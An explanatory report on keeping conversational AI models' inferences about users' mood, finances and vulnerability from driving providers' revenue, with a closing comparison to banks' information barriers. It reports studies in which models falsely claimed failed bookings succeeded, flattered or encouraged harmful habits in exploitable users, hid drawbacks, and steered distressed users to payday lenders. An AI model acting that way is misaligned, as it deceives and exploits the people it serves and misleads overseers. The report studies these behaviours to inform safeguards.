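# Separating an AI model's inferences about users from its maker's commercial objectives

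## Inferences, commercial objectives and the routes between them

To answer questions well, a conversational AI model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude has to infer things about the person asking. The company that runs the model has to earn money from that person, or from businesses that want to reach them. To keep the model's inferences from steering how it earns that money, the company needs an information barrier, which is a set of rules, structures and checks meant to stop information in one part of an organisation or system from affecting another. Banks and law firms have used such barriers for decades, but AI companies have only begun to promise them.

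In this report, *user state* means what is true of a user at the time of a conversation, such as their mood, needs, finances, health or susceptibility to persuasion. An *inference* is a conclusion about the user that the model draws from text or behaviour, whether or not it appears in writing. A *commercial objective* is any quantity tied to the provider's income or influence that training, ranking or product decisions are meant to raise, including non-monetary quantities such as clicks and renewals.

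Suppose someone asks a chatbot at one in the morning what loans they could get. Their card balances have grown for months, and a payment is due on Friday. They never mention being frightened, but a model can infer from the hour, the phrasing and the question that they are anxious and short of money. A debt counsellor who drew the same conclusion would slow the conversation down, whereas a payday lender would use it to close the sale.

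Much of what people now ask these systems is personal. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reported OpenAI data showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer requests and that advice overtook writing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that in October 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it.

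### How providers earn

Advertising is the newest source of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's advertising had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue less than 200 days after launch. In most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or outcomes such as sales, so an advertisement earns more when it reaches someone likely to click or buy.

Subscriptions are an older source of revenue than advertising, and the two now overlap. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes an $8-a-month plan, Go, that carries advertisements, and more expensive plans, Plus and Pro, that do not. Commissions are a third source: a seller pays the provider a share when a purchase goes through the assistant. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) lists checkout or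 instant-purchase features from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, which make such payments practical. Retention, meaning that users keep coming back, earns nothing directly, but all three sources depend on it. So a company that refuses advertising, as Anthropic does for Claude, still has the commercial objective of getting subscribers to renew.

Mixing advertising with subscriptions changes who gets served and what they pay. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, modelled a monopoly platform that chooses a response quality *q*, an advertising intensity *α* (from 0 to 1) and a price *T* for each type of consumer. Consumers differ in how much they value quality, *θ*, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each gets

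U = θq(1 − δα) − T,

where *δ* is the share of quality that full advertising destroys. The platform's advertising income from that consumer is

R = λqα + r(α − α²/2).

Here *λ* is the extra advertising income that better service brings, and *r* governs the income from showing advertisements whatever the quality.

With subscriptions alone, the platform offers nothing useful to the lower half of consumers, because a decent cheap plan would tempt premium customers to trade down. Advertising lowers the cut-off for useful service from 1/2 to 1/2 − λ/(2(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.6 and λ = 0.2, values that Ji and colleagues use in their illustrations, the cut-off falls to 0.25, and a further quarter of consumers get useful service. But the middle plans get worse, which leaves premium users with a weaker alternative, so the platform charges them more for the same ad-free service.

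Limiting advertising can help consumers, but it does not always do so. In one worked example, total consumer surplus is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.049 with advertising capped at 78% of its maximum. Where some consumers get no useful service, imposing a slight limit on previously unlimited advertising makes consumers worse off overall.

The term that matters most for information barriers is *λ*. Ji and colleagues justify it by supposing that better service produces richer conversations and therefore better inferences about what the user might buy. A barrier that cut this link completely would push *λ* towards zero, and in the model the newly served quarter would lose their service again. But part of *δ* comes from users who hold back context because they distrust the advertising. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% expected to become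 less willing to use personalization once advertisements arrived. A barrier that users trusted could restore some of that willingness. Nobody has measured *λ* for a real chatbot, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

### Training, memory and release

A developer first trains a *base model* on a very large body of text by having it predict what comes next. Worried people write differently from calm ones, so a model that learns the difference predicts better, even though nobody instructs it to study people.

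The next stages, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), turn this predictor into an assistant. The company fine-tunes the base model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness and safety, and also whether users like the response. Both stages change the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour.

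Memory software saves notes or passages from earlier conversations and adds them to the text the model reads in later ones. Something a user revealed on Tuesday can therefore affect an answer on Friday without any retraining.

Before releasing a new version, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experts try it by hand, and then conducts an A/B test that gives it to a small number of users. The company compares users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use.

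### Five routes from inference to revenue

An inference about a user can affect the provider's income in five ways:

1. **The answer:** the model words its own reply to suit the commercial objective.
2. **The data feed:** conversation data passes to a separate advertising or sales system.
3. **The training signal:** feedback and rewards teach the model which responses pay.
4. **The choice of version:** the company picks among models by business metrics.
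5. **The staff:** employees see user data and act on it.

On the answer route, a provider might have a deal with lenders and mention it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's words. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a case almost identical to the debt example. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote well-known payday lenders when the user's benefit required it. That should almost never be the case, because payday loans are short-term, expensive and tend to trap borrowers in debt. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders in more than 60% of runs, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 1% or fewer. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

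The loan test had no comfortable user for comparison, so its results don't show whether distress raised the rate. The team's flight-booking test comes closer to isolating the effect of an inference about the user. The models chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, and details in the request hinted at the user's social position. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed privileged and 49% of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged. The inference therefore affected the commercial result, mostly in the poorer user's favour. But when the user could afford neither ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one in about 31% of cases.

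Instructing a model to persuade makes its inferences about the user more useful to the seller. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models given this instruction tailored their pitch to the user 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the change a commercial intervention makes to the probability that the system recommends or selects a product, for the same user in the same context. They include influence through framing, so an answer can be influenced without naming a product. A reply to the person in debt could dwell on how quickly a loan arrives and pass over the free debt adviser. The inference matters if the influence is greater when the user seems anxious. Users can push back with a counter-prompt, though someone frightened at one in the morning may be less likely to try one. In *Just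 Ask for a Table* (2026), the best short counter-prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero in two models from OpenAI.

The data feed does not change the assistant's answer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT's advertising system selects advertisements separately from the system that writes replies, but reads the conversation to do so. Depending on country and settings, OpenAI also lets it use the user's wider ChatGPT history. Meta may use conversations with its assistant to personalize advertisements across its other apps. Here, the person in debt could get a sober, honest answer with a lender's advertisement underneath.

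OpenAI has rules against some of this. Its January 2026 principles barred advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics and gave health, mental health and politics as examples, but not debt. By October the company was describing guardrails that help keep advertisements out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and these contexts may well include the late-night message. But to apply that rule, some system has to infer that the user is vulnerable, so the inference reaches the commercial side even when it is used there only to withhold an advertisement. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* also announced tests of Sponsored Agents, in which clicking an advertisement opens a chat with the business's own agent instead of the provider's assistant. A borrower might then repeat the whole story to the lender.

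Training can link inferences about users to commercial objectives even when no advertiser is involved. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, whose training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company made this diagnosis after the fact and reported no experiment that isolated the cause, but the debt example illustrates the mechanism. "You'll be fine, and a consolidation loan is a sensible step" will probably earn more thumbs-up than a request to list every balance. Over thousands of such conversations, training would favour soothing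 anxious users. The model's weights would encode this pattern, so no database would need to record that a user was anxious.

The same episode shows how a company chooses which version to release. Some expert testers had told OpenAI that the new model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI followed the users' response and later called that the wrong decision. If one version suggests that the person in debt phone a non-profit adviser in the morning and the conversation ends, while another keeps the person talking and coming back, a manager who compares only averages will see better retention for the second. The manager may then release it without ever learning that debt had anything to do with the result. OpenAI says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but this does not rule out other metrics, such as renewals. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*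 (2026) also gave aggregate measures, including unchanged trust metrics and low dismissal rates, among its reasons for expanding the advertising pilot.

Staff are the most traditional route and the closest to the problem that banks' information barriers address. An analyst with access to conversations might notice a cluster of late-night questions about debt and suggest a new advertising category to the sales team. In its privacy principle, OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers but does not mention employees.

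### Access bars and use bars

A barrier can be an *access bar*, which keeps information from the decision-maker, or a *use bar*, which lets the decision-maker have the information but forbids acting on it for a given purpose. An advertising system that never sees the debt conversation is behind an access bar. A system that reads the conversation in order to withhold advertisements, but may not use the user's distress to choose them, is under a use bar. An auditor can check an access bar by tracing where the data went. A use bar is much harder to check because the auditor has to find out why a decision was made.

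A provider could in principle bar its advertising system or sales staff from seeing what a model infers about users. This would not work for the model that writes the answer, because it has to read the user's message, which is the evidence for those inferences. For example, a model that reads a question about loans can infer that the user is in financial trouble.

Preventing the model from making inferences about the user would also hurt the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading models to questions about health and money, including debt management. A fourth model scored each answer for safety, once with a profile of the user and once without. For highly vulnerable users, the score dropped from 5 out of 7 to 3 when the profile was included. Advice that suits an average person can be dangerous to someone with no savings.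 Including as many as five personal facts in the question did not fully close the gap. The researchers did not validate the fourth model's scores against human experts at scale, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact scores.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) supplied the background to the answering model instead. Across eight models that handle images as well as text, this background raised scores on every dimension of safety measured. Without it, the models fell back on stock advice such as consulting a professional, and none could reliably infer a hidden vulnerability from the conversation and image. But *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how remembered personal context can also make a model less safe, by leading it to read a harmful request as legitimate.

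A barrier for the answering model therefore usually has to be a use bar, which lets the model use an inference such as "anxious and short of money" to help the user but not to sell to them. A provider can also add an access bar that keeps the commercial objective from the model. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the payday lenders reached the models through the system prompt, and a provider can leave them out of it. But this doesn't stop a reward signal or a release decision from favouring the profitable answer, since neither has to name a sponsor.

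## Why revenue-seeking training makes use of what a model infers

Rewarding a model for revenue can teach it to give different users different answers, even if the reward isn't tied to a particular sponsor, because the most profitable answer often depends on who is asking. This requires that the model can tell kinds of users apart and that treating them differently earns a higher reward. Measurements since 2023 leave little doubt that models can tell users apart. Whether treating them differently raises the reward depends on the business, though simple arithmetic suggests that it often will.

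### What models can tell about a user

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine leading language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to infer eight personal attributes, such as age, income, relationship status and location, from Reddit comments. The models read about eleven comments from each of 520 users. Their first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and the right answer was among their first three guesses up to 95% of the time. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne based on a complaint about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

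The researchers wrote the answer key themselves by reading the profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine, so the 85% figure measures agreement with a careful human reader. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took about 1/240 of the time. These savings matter more than the accuracy, because a person could always have profiled a stranger this way, but paying people to do it for every customer would have been hard.

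Even after anonymisation software had removed explicit personal details from the comments, the models could still infer many attributes from slang and context. Each such clue is a *proxy*, a permitted piece of information that reveals a forbidden one. Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to draw out personal details through innocent-looking questions. It succeeded, which shows that a chatbot can obtain more than its users volunteer.

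In those tests the researchers asked the models outright. A model can also hold an inference that it never states, and Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, went looking for some. They worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta, and examined its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a conversation. For each attribute they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers of the form

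p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩),

where *x* is a list of 5,120 activations, *θ* is a list of learned weights and *σ* squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If something this simple can read an attribute from the activations, the model has already done most of the work of inferring it. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified the user's age group with 98% accuracy, gender with 94%, education with 96% and socioeconomic status with 97%.

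These figures are probably too high for real conversations, because language models played the users, and a model told to act like a poor person may give more clues than a poor person would. Chen and colleagues' next experiment is more convincing. They changed the activations directly, pushing them towards one type of user or another, and compared the answers. Across 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 could match the answers to the type of user in at least 93% of cases. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said no direct flights were available. Nobody had given the model a commercial objective, but changing its representation of the user still made its answer worse.

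Both of those studies used models now several generations old and measured attributes that hardly change between conversations. A sales pitch may depend more on whether the person is having a bad night. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that language models represent emotions as directions in their activations, and that linear probes could read them across eight datasets in five languages. They could also shift the emotion a model perceived in a text while keeping the text's meaning the same.

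*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) compared how well a small probe and the model's own answers identified the emotion in a message. The probe did better for every model and size tested. Fine-tuning also made the signal clearer, so turning a base model into an assistant seems to improve its ability to detect emotion. A model's answers can draw on more than it reports, so asking it what it has inferred may not reveal everything.

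### What an inference is worth

Suppose a chatbot can choose whether to make a sales pitch. Half its users are distressed and half are calm. A pitch earns 3 from a distressed user, who is likely to buy, and loses 1 from a calm user, who finds it irritating and uses the product less.

| Policy | Distressed user | Calm user | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pitch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitch to everyone | 3 | −1 | 1 |
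| Pitch only to distressed users | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A system that cannot tell the users apart does best by pitching to everyone, for an average of 1. A system that can tell them apart earns 1.5, so the inference is worth 0.5 per user. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. In general,

V = E[maxₐ r(a, s)] − maxₐ E[r(a, s)],

where *s* is the user's state, *a* is the action, *r* is the reward and *E* takes the average over users. To the left of the minus sign the action can depend on the state, and to the right a single action has to serve everybody. *V* is never negative, and it is zero only if the same action is best in every state. In all other cases the reward creates a *response incentive*, which means that the best policy must vary with the user's state.

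Nobody in this example intends harm. The provider asks for a higher average income, the reward has no term for the user's welfare, and distressed users happen to bring in more money. With a different reward, the same inference would serve the user. A debt charity that scored its chatbot on whether clients were solvent a year later would also benefit from knowing which clients were distressed, but its chatbot would learn to treat them very differently.

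Real inferences are sometimes wrong. If the system identifies each state correctly with probability *p*, pitching only to users who seem distressed earns an average of 2p − 0.5 per user. That beats pitching to everyone only if *p* is above 75%. At 90% accuracy, it earns 0.3 more per user than pitching to everyone. At 70% it earns less, so the inference has no value.

Now suppose only 2% of users are distressed. Pitching to everyone loses 0.92 per user, so a system that cannot tell users apart will never pitch, which protects the distressed users. A system with perfect inference removes that protection by pitching only to them, and earns 0.06 per user overall. Targeting needs higher accuracy to be profitable in this case, about 94%, because even a small rate of false alarms among the calm majority cancels the gains. But as models get better at reading people, it becomes profitable to target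 smaller and smaller groups.

Revenue-seeking training discourages a model from exploiting customers only if the reward includes the money lost when they later leave. Wu and colleagues argue that a platform's survival often depends on users finding it helpful. If distressed buyers regretted the purchase and cancelled their subscriptions, at a cost of 4 each, the pitch would lose money with them too, and the best policy would be to drop it. But a click registers within seconds, while a cancellation may come months later, after the training run has finished.

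Reinforcement learning does not calculate any of these averages, but it will strengthen pitching after anxious messages if pitches bring in revenue then and not after calm messages. The model already represents the user's anxiety, so training only has to connect that representation to the pitch.

### Training on users who are easy to influence

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that closely matches the 2% case, except that the reward was users' approval instead of income. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chat model, and had it talk to simulated users. Another language model rated the replies as each user would, from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained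 the model on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

In the therapy-like part of the experiment, users described problems such as smoking, gambling or overspending. Some users were "gameable", meaning that they gave high ratings to harmful replies that encouraged the habit. The others preferred sound advice. The model also saw notes about each user, which for gameable users included traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily.

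Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have brought bad ratings from the majority, so the model earned the most reward by treating the two groups differently. In one extreme case, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. A trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

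Because the notes more or less labelled these people as gullible, Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the gameable users were those who liked red rather than blue. The model learned to exploit the red group, and did so faster than it had with the gullibility notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first. This result is a problem for any barrier that works by hiding sensitive facts, because a model can learn to exploit users from a detail that merely correlates with those facts, even one that a reviewer would not think to remove.

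In another version, the opening information was identical for both groups, so the model could identify gameable users only through the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and in 20% of conversations with the others. Poor inference did not prevent the exploitation, and it spread some of it to people who would not reward it. This fits the arithmetic above, in which exploitation yields a net gain despite some false alarms if the gains from the remaining cases are large enough.

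Not every harmful behaviour in the study relied on differences between users. In a booking task, the software always failed, and users gave low ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which worked because no user could see the error. In a third task, people asked whether they should try something risky, such as online gambling. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks to get more of them to go ahead. This is a *control incentive*, a reward structure under which the best policy gains by changing a fact about the user. The researchers admit that the set-up was unrealistic, but training a chatbot for revenue could similarly reward it for making users dependent if dependent users earn the company more.

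The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model replaced its lies with subtler tactics, such as asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

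The team also had a model write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence about motives. But it suggests that an auditor who searched the reasoning for a plan to exploit anyone would usually find none.

Because the experiment used simulated users, it doesn't show how often this would happen in a real product. The models were also small, the largest being a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. But for the result to hold, only a small minority of real users need to approve of advice that is bad for them, which is plausible. The closest real-world parallel is OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, which also learned partly from thumbs-up ratings.

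Williams and colleagues point out that user feedback is in one way more dangerous than ratings from paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but cannot adapt them to the individual. A user who gives feedback, by contrast, has just given the model pages of evidence about what will please them. The same is true when the reward is revenue, since the person chatting is usually the one who clicks, buys or renews.

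### Recommendations that vary with the user's means

Wu and colleagues tested commercial models without retraining them. They put the commercial objective in the system prompt, so their results show what models do with an inference when the sponsor appears only in the prompt.

In the flight-booking test, the gap between users who seemed privileged and those who seemed disadvantaged averaged about 15 percentage points, but it varied widely among the 23 models. It was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 and only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini 3 Pro also had a large gap, though the paper gives it as 47 points in one place and 57 in another. Three weaker models had a slight gap in the opposite direction. Letting models reason step by step before answering widened the gap, mainly by raising the rate for privileged users by 17.5 points. The 9-point drop for disadvantaged users was within the margin of error.

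*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments on twelve models and found the same pattern. All ten open-source models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed richer. The gap was statistically significant on its own in three of them, at 21 to 24 points.

So models do use what they infer about a user's finances when they make commercial recommendations, but it is less clear that they use it to make money. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blog's response to the study, objected that the models were following instructions, and that a richer traveller may well prefer to pay more for a better airline. The first objection is only partly right, since the prompt made a suggestion and left the choice to the model. The second is harder to dismiss, because the extra cost does matter less to someone with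 more money. But the sponsored airline was not systematically better, since Wu and colleagues assigned the sponsors at random.

A further test by Wu and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They told the models both the user's wealth and the commission that the company would earn, and fitted the results to

P = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γkc₁).

*P* is the probability that the model recommends the sponsored flight, *c₁* is that flight's price, *c₀* is the price of the cheaper flight, *w* is the user's wealth and *k* is the commission rate. The coefficient *β* measures how strongly the model responds to the cost to the user, and *γ* measures how strongly it responds to the company's commission. An extra $700 is 70% of the wealth of someone with $1,000 but only 0.35% of the wealth of someone with $200,000, so a model with a high *β* will steer the poorer person to the cheaper flight.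 A revenue-seeking model would have a high *γ*.

Most models responded to the cost to the user, but their response to commission was less consistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, *β* was 2.57 and *γ* was 0.01. Wu and colleagues warn that some models already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. The replication's results are clearer for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that both teams tested. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points, and not always upwards.

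The models acted like a shop assistant who has heard that the manager wants to sell a certain brand, and who mentions it mainly to customers who can afford it. They didn't act like a salesperson on commission, which makes sense because the system prompt named a sponsor but no training had rewarded them for a sale. The gap between rich and poor users therefore doesn't prove exploitation. It does show that what the models infer about users already affects their recommendations, so a reward based on sales could train them to use those inferences to sell more.

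Poorer users can't count on this consideration either. Another test measured how often models brought up a sponsored airline after the user had already chosen one that was not a sponsor. When reasoning step by step, Llama 4 Maverick did so for 53% of disadvantaged users and 31% of privileged ones, and Qwen-3 Next for 55% and 31%. Gemini 3 Pro did so less often for disadvantaged users (66%) than for privileged ones (93%). When GPT-5.1 with reasoning brought up the sponsored flight, it also described that flight more favourably than the user's own choice 18% of the time for disadvantaged users and 43% of the time for privileged ones.

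### Favour to a sponsor, whoever is asking

Much of the other evidence about advertising in chatbots concerns whether models favor sponsors regardless of the user's state. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the user asked for help with a mathematics problem and the system prompt named some paid study services. Every model tried to solve the problem, but Claude 4.5 Opus also mentioned a study service in 25% of responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%. When models recommended a sponsored flight to someone who had asked for a different one, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Telling a model whose interests to favor helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often chose the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the prompt told them to consider only the customer.

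*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes the experiment in Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) as varying the party to whom an AI shopping agent is delegated. Wadi and Ma's subtitle refers to the result as "role-induced sponsorship bias". Because the result concerns the role assigned to the agent, it bears more on the provider's instructions than on what the model infers about the shopper.

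The payday-loan test produced the most disturbing of these results. In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the ten open-source models did so in 958 of 1,000. The test did not include a financially comfortable user for comparison, so these results are not evidence that the models targeted the user because of that distress.

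The count may be too high. *Just Ask for a Table* used a keyword search that included "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would have counted as promoting one. The researchers read 30 replies and estimated that such errors affected fewer than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to support that figure. Even if none of the 30 had been miscounted, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. The promotion rate would still be very high after a correction of that size.

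The same researchers tested their counter-prompts only on the choice between flights. Asking for a neutral table works when the user has two comparable products and knows that a comparison would help. Someone who needs money by Friday may have only the name of one lender. The researchers doubt that such a person can shop around, and conclude that safety training is the only remaining control.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* offers the best measurement here, with real participants, of how much a sponsored chatbot could change what people do. In two experiments, 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book, and the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants picked one, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored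 books first, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% did.

With a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% of participants still chose one, and the drop was not statistically significant. When the researchers told the chatbot to be subtle, the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, but participants also found the persuasion harder to spot. Their score for correctly naming the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. A provider that wanted to avoid complaints could accept the smaller effect and still lead far more people to choose sponsored books than a search page would.

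Participants did not clearly end up worse off. When offered a dollar in place of their book, those who had faced persuasion kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, compared with 1 point in the search group. A slightly less enjoyable book is a small loss, and a payday loan would be a much larger one. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, the experiment measures how well a pitch works, not what a chatbot could achieve by choosing whom to pitch to. Williams and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to make that choice, but their users were simulated.

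## Information barriers in banks and what the evidence shows

Banks faced a version of this problem long before chatbots existed. A large bank advises companies on mergers and lends them money, but it also trades shares, manages funds and publishes research. Its advisers may know weeks ahead that a client plans to buy a rival, and its traders could make a lot of money if they knew it too. Regulators have inspected banks' information barriers for decades, and economists can look for leaks in trading records, so banks offer unusually good evidence on whether an organisation can hold valuable information without profiting from it.

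### Following a deal through the barrier

Suppose a company hires a bank to advise it on taking over a publicly traded competitor. The bankers now hold *material non-public information*. *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2025), a practice guide for American firms, gives the legal tests. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important when deciding whether to buy or sell, or if publishing it would significantly change the overall picture investors have. It is non-public until it has reached investors generally. A planned takeover easily meets both tests.

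Since 1988, American law has required broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of inside information. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, can penalise a firm for inadequate policies even if nobody traded on such information. Sacks and Blau cite its 2008 settlement with Chanin Capital as an example.

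The bank divides its staff into a private side and a public side. The private side includes investment bankers and lenders, whom the bank presumes to hold secrets. The public side includes sales staff and traders, who do not routinely receive them. The two sides work in physically separate areas and use separate databases, to keep traders from accessing the private side's information. Even on the private side, only people who need a piece of information are supposed to get it.

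Firms have a legal incentive to restrict access to inside information. Under a rule from 2000, a firm can defend itself against a charge of insider trading by showing that whoever made the trade did not know the inside information, and that the firm had reasonable policies to keep traders from learning it. The firm cannot use this defence if the trader knew about a planned takeover, even if he swears that he ignored it.

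The bankers report the assignment to the control room, a group that gathers confidential information from all over the firm. If its staff judge the takeover to be material, they put the target company on the *watch list*. Everyone except the people who know about the deal can still trade the target's shares, and compliance staff monitor the trades. Very few employees may see the watch list, because a trader who noticed a new name on it could guess that a deal was coming.

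The control room can also put a company on the *restricted list*. This can stop the bank from trading the company's shares for its own account, recommending them to clients or soliciting orders for them, and can stop employees from buying them personally. The restrictions also apply to people who know nothing about the deal, so nobody has to establish why a trader bought the shares. OpenAI's rule against advertisements near sensitive topics is similar, since it prohibits the advertisements regardless of the motive for showing them.

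Sometimes the private side needs help from the public side, such as a trader's opinion on how the market would absorb a large sale of shares. Firms call this *wall-crossing*. Compliance staff should approve and monitor it and keep a written record. Once the trader knows about the deal, they come under the same limits as the bankers.

Compliance staff review trades in companies on either list. When a trade looks suspicious, they open an investigation and record the security, the date, the accounts involved and the outcome. Many firms also review earlier trading once a deal becomes public. Employees receive training on the rules and sign a statement that they know them.

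### What examiners found in 2012

An SEC staff report (September 2012) described how these arrangements worked in practice. The report drew on examinations of 19 firms, according to *Broker Dealer Concepts Information Barriers at Broker Dealers*, a summary by the law firm Proskauer. The SEC examined six of the largest firms, and two industry regulators examined the other 13.

The examiners were most concerned about informal, undocumented conversations between people who held secrets and people who could profit from them. Firms considered these contacts too numerous to document, so they relied on general prohibitions and on staff reporting themselves. Some firms also formally shared secrets with traders for a legitimate business reason, then did no focused review of what those traders bought and sold.

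Some firms also classed certain senior executives as "above the wall". These executives could receive secrets from one business while running another that might profit from them, with few restrictions and little monitoring. Banks' controls were weakest for these employees, who most resemble the model that writes a chatbot's answers because both are, at best, barred only from using the information they receive.

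Other gaps were more mundane. Some private areas had glass walls, so passers-by could see confidential material. Some firms waited for a formal mandate before putting a company on a monitoring list, even though their bankers had known about the deal for some time. At other firms, staff reviewing emails checked the names of the sender and recipients but not the contents.

Better-run firms recorded which employees had opened confidential electronic files. They also extended their surveillance to credit default swaps, warrants and other instruments, because someone who cannot safely buy a company's shares may be able to profit from something linked to them. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) quotes the examiners' finding that firms had generally fixed the problems raised in a 1990 review. By 2012, firms trained staff more formally and kept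 better records of wall-crossings. Inspection therefore improved the barriers, but this took up to two decades and did not address the informal conversations.

### Studies that found leaks

Examiners can check whether a firm has a policy but cannot easily tell whether confidential information leaked despite it. Economists have instead looked for the effects of such leaks.

*Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?* (Martin and Chen, 2011) studies the barrier between a bank's lending and research arms. A borrower often gives its bank revenue projections and financial statements that the public never sees. If the barrier works, the bank's research analysts don't see them either, so their forecasts of the borrower's earnings should not improve when the bank makes a loan.

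The researchers matched records of syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, with analysts' earnings forecasts. They compared each analyst's forecasts for a borrower before and after the loan. To rule out general improvement, they also examined the same analyst's forecasts for companies that had not borrowed from the bank and outside analysts' forecasts for the same borrower. After the loan, the lending bank's analysts became more accurate by about 17% of the average forecast error.

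This improvement alone wouldn't prove a leak, because an analyst might work harder on a company that has become an important client. But it appeared only when the bank was the lead arranger of the loan, not when it was just one of the lenders. It was also concentrated among borrowers with bad news and loans with financial covenants, which are conditions on the borrower's finances that the lender has to monitor. Extra effort could explain the difference between lead arrangers and other lenders, since the lead bank has the closer relationship. A leak explains that difference too, and it also explains why the improvement was concentrated among borrowers with bad news, which is harder to explain by extra effort.

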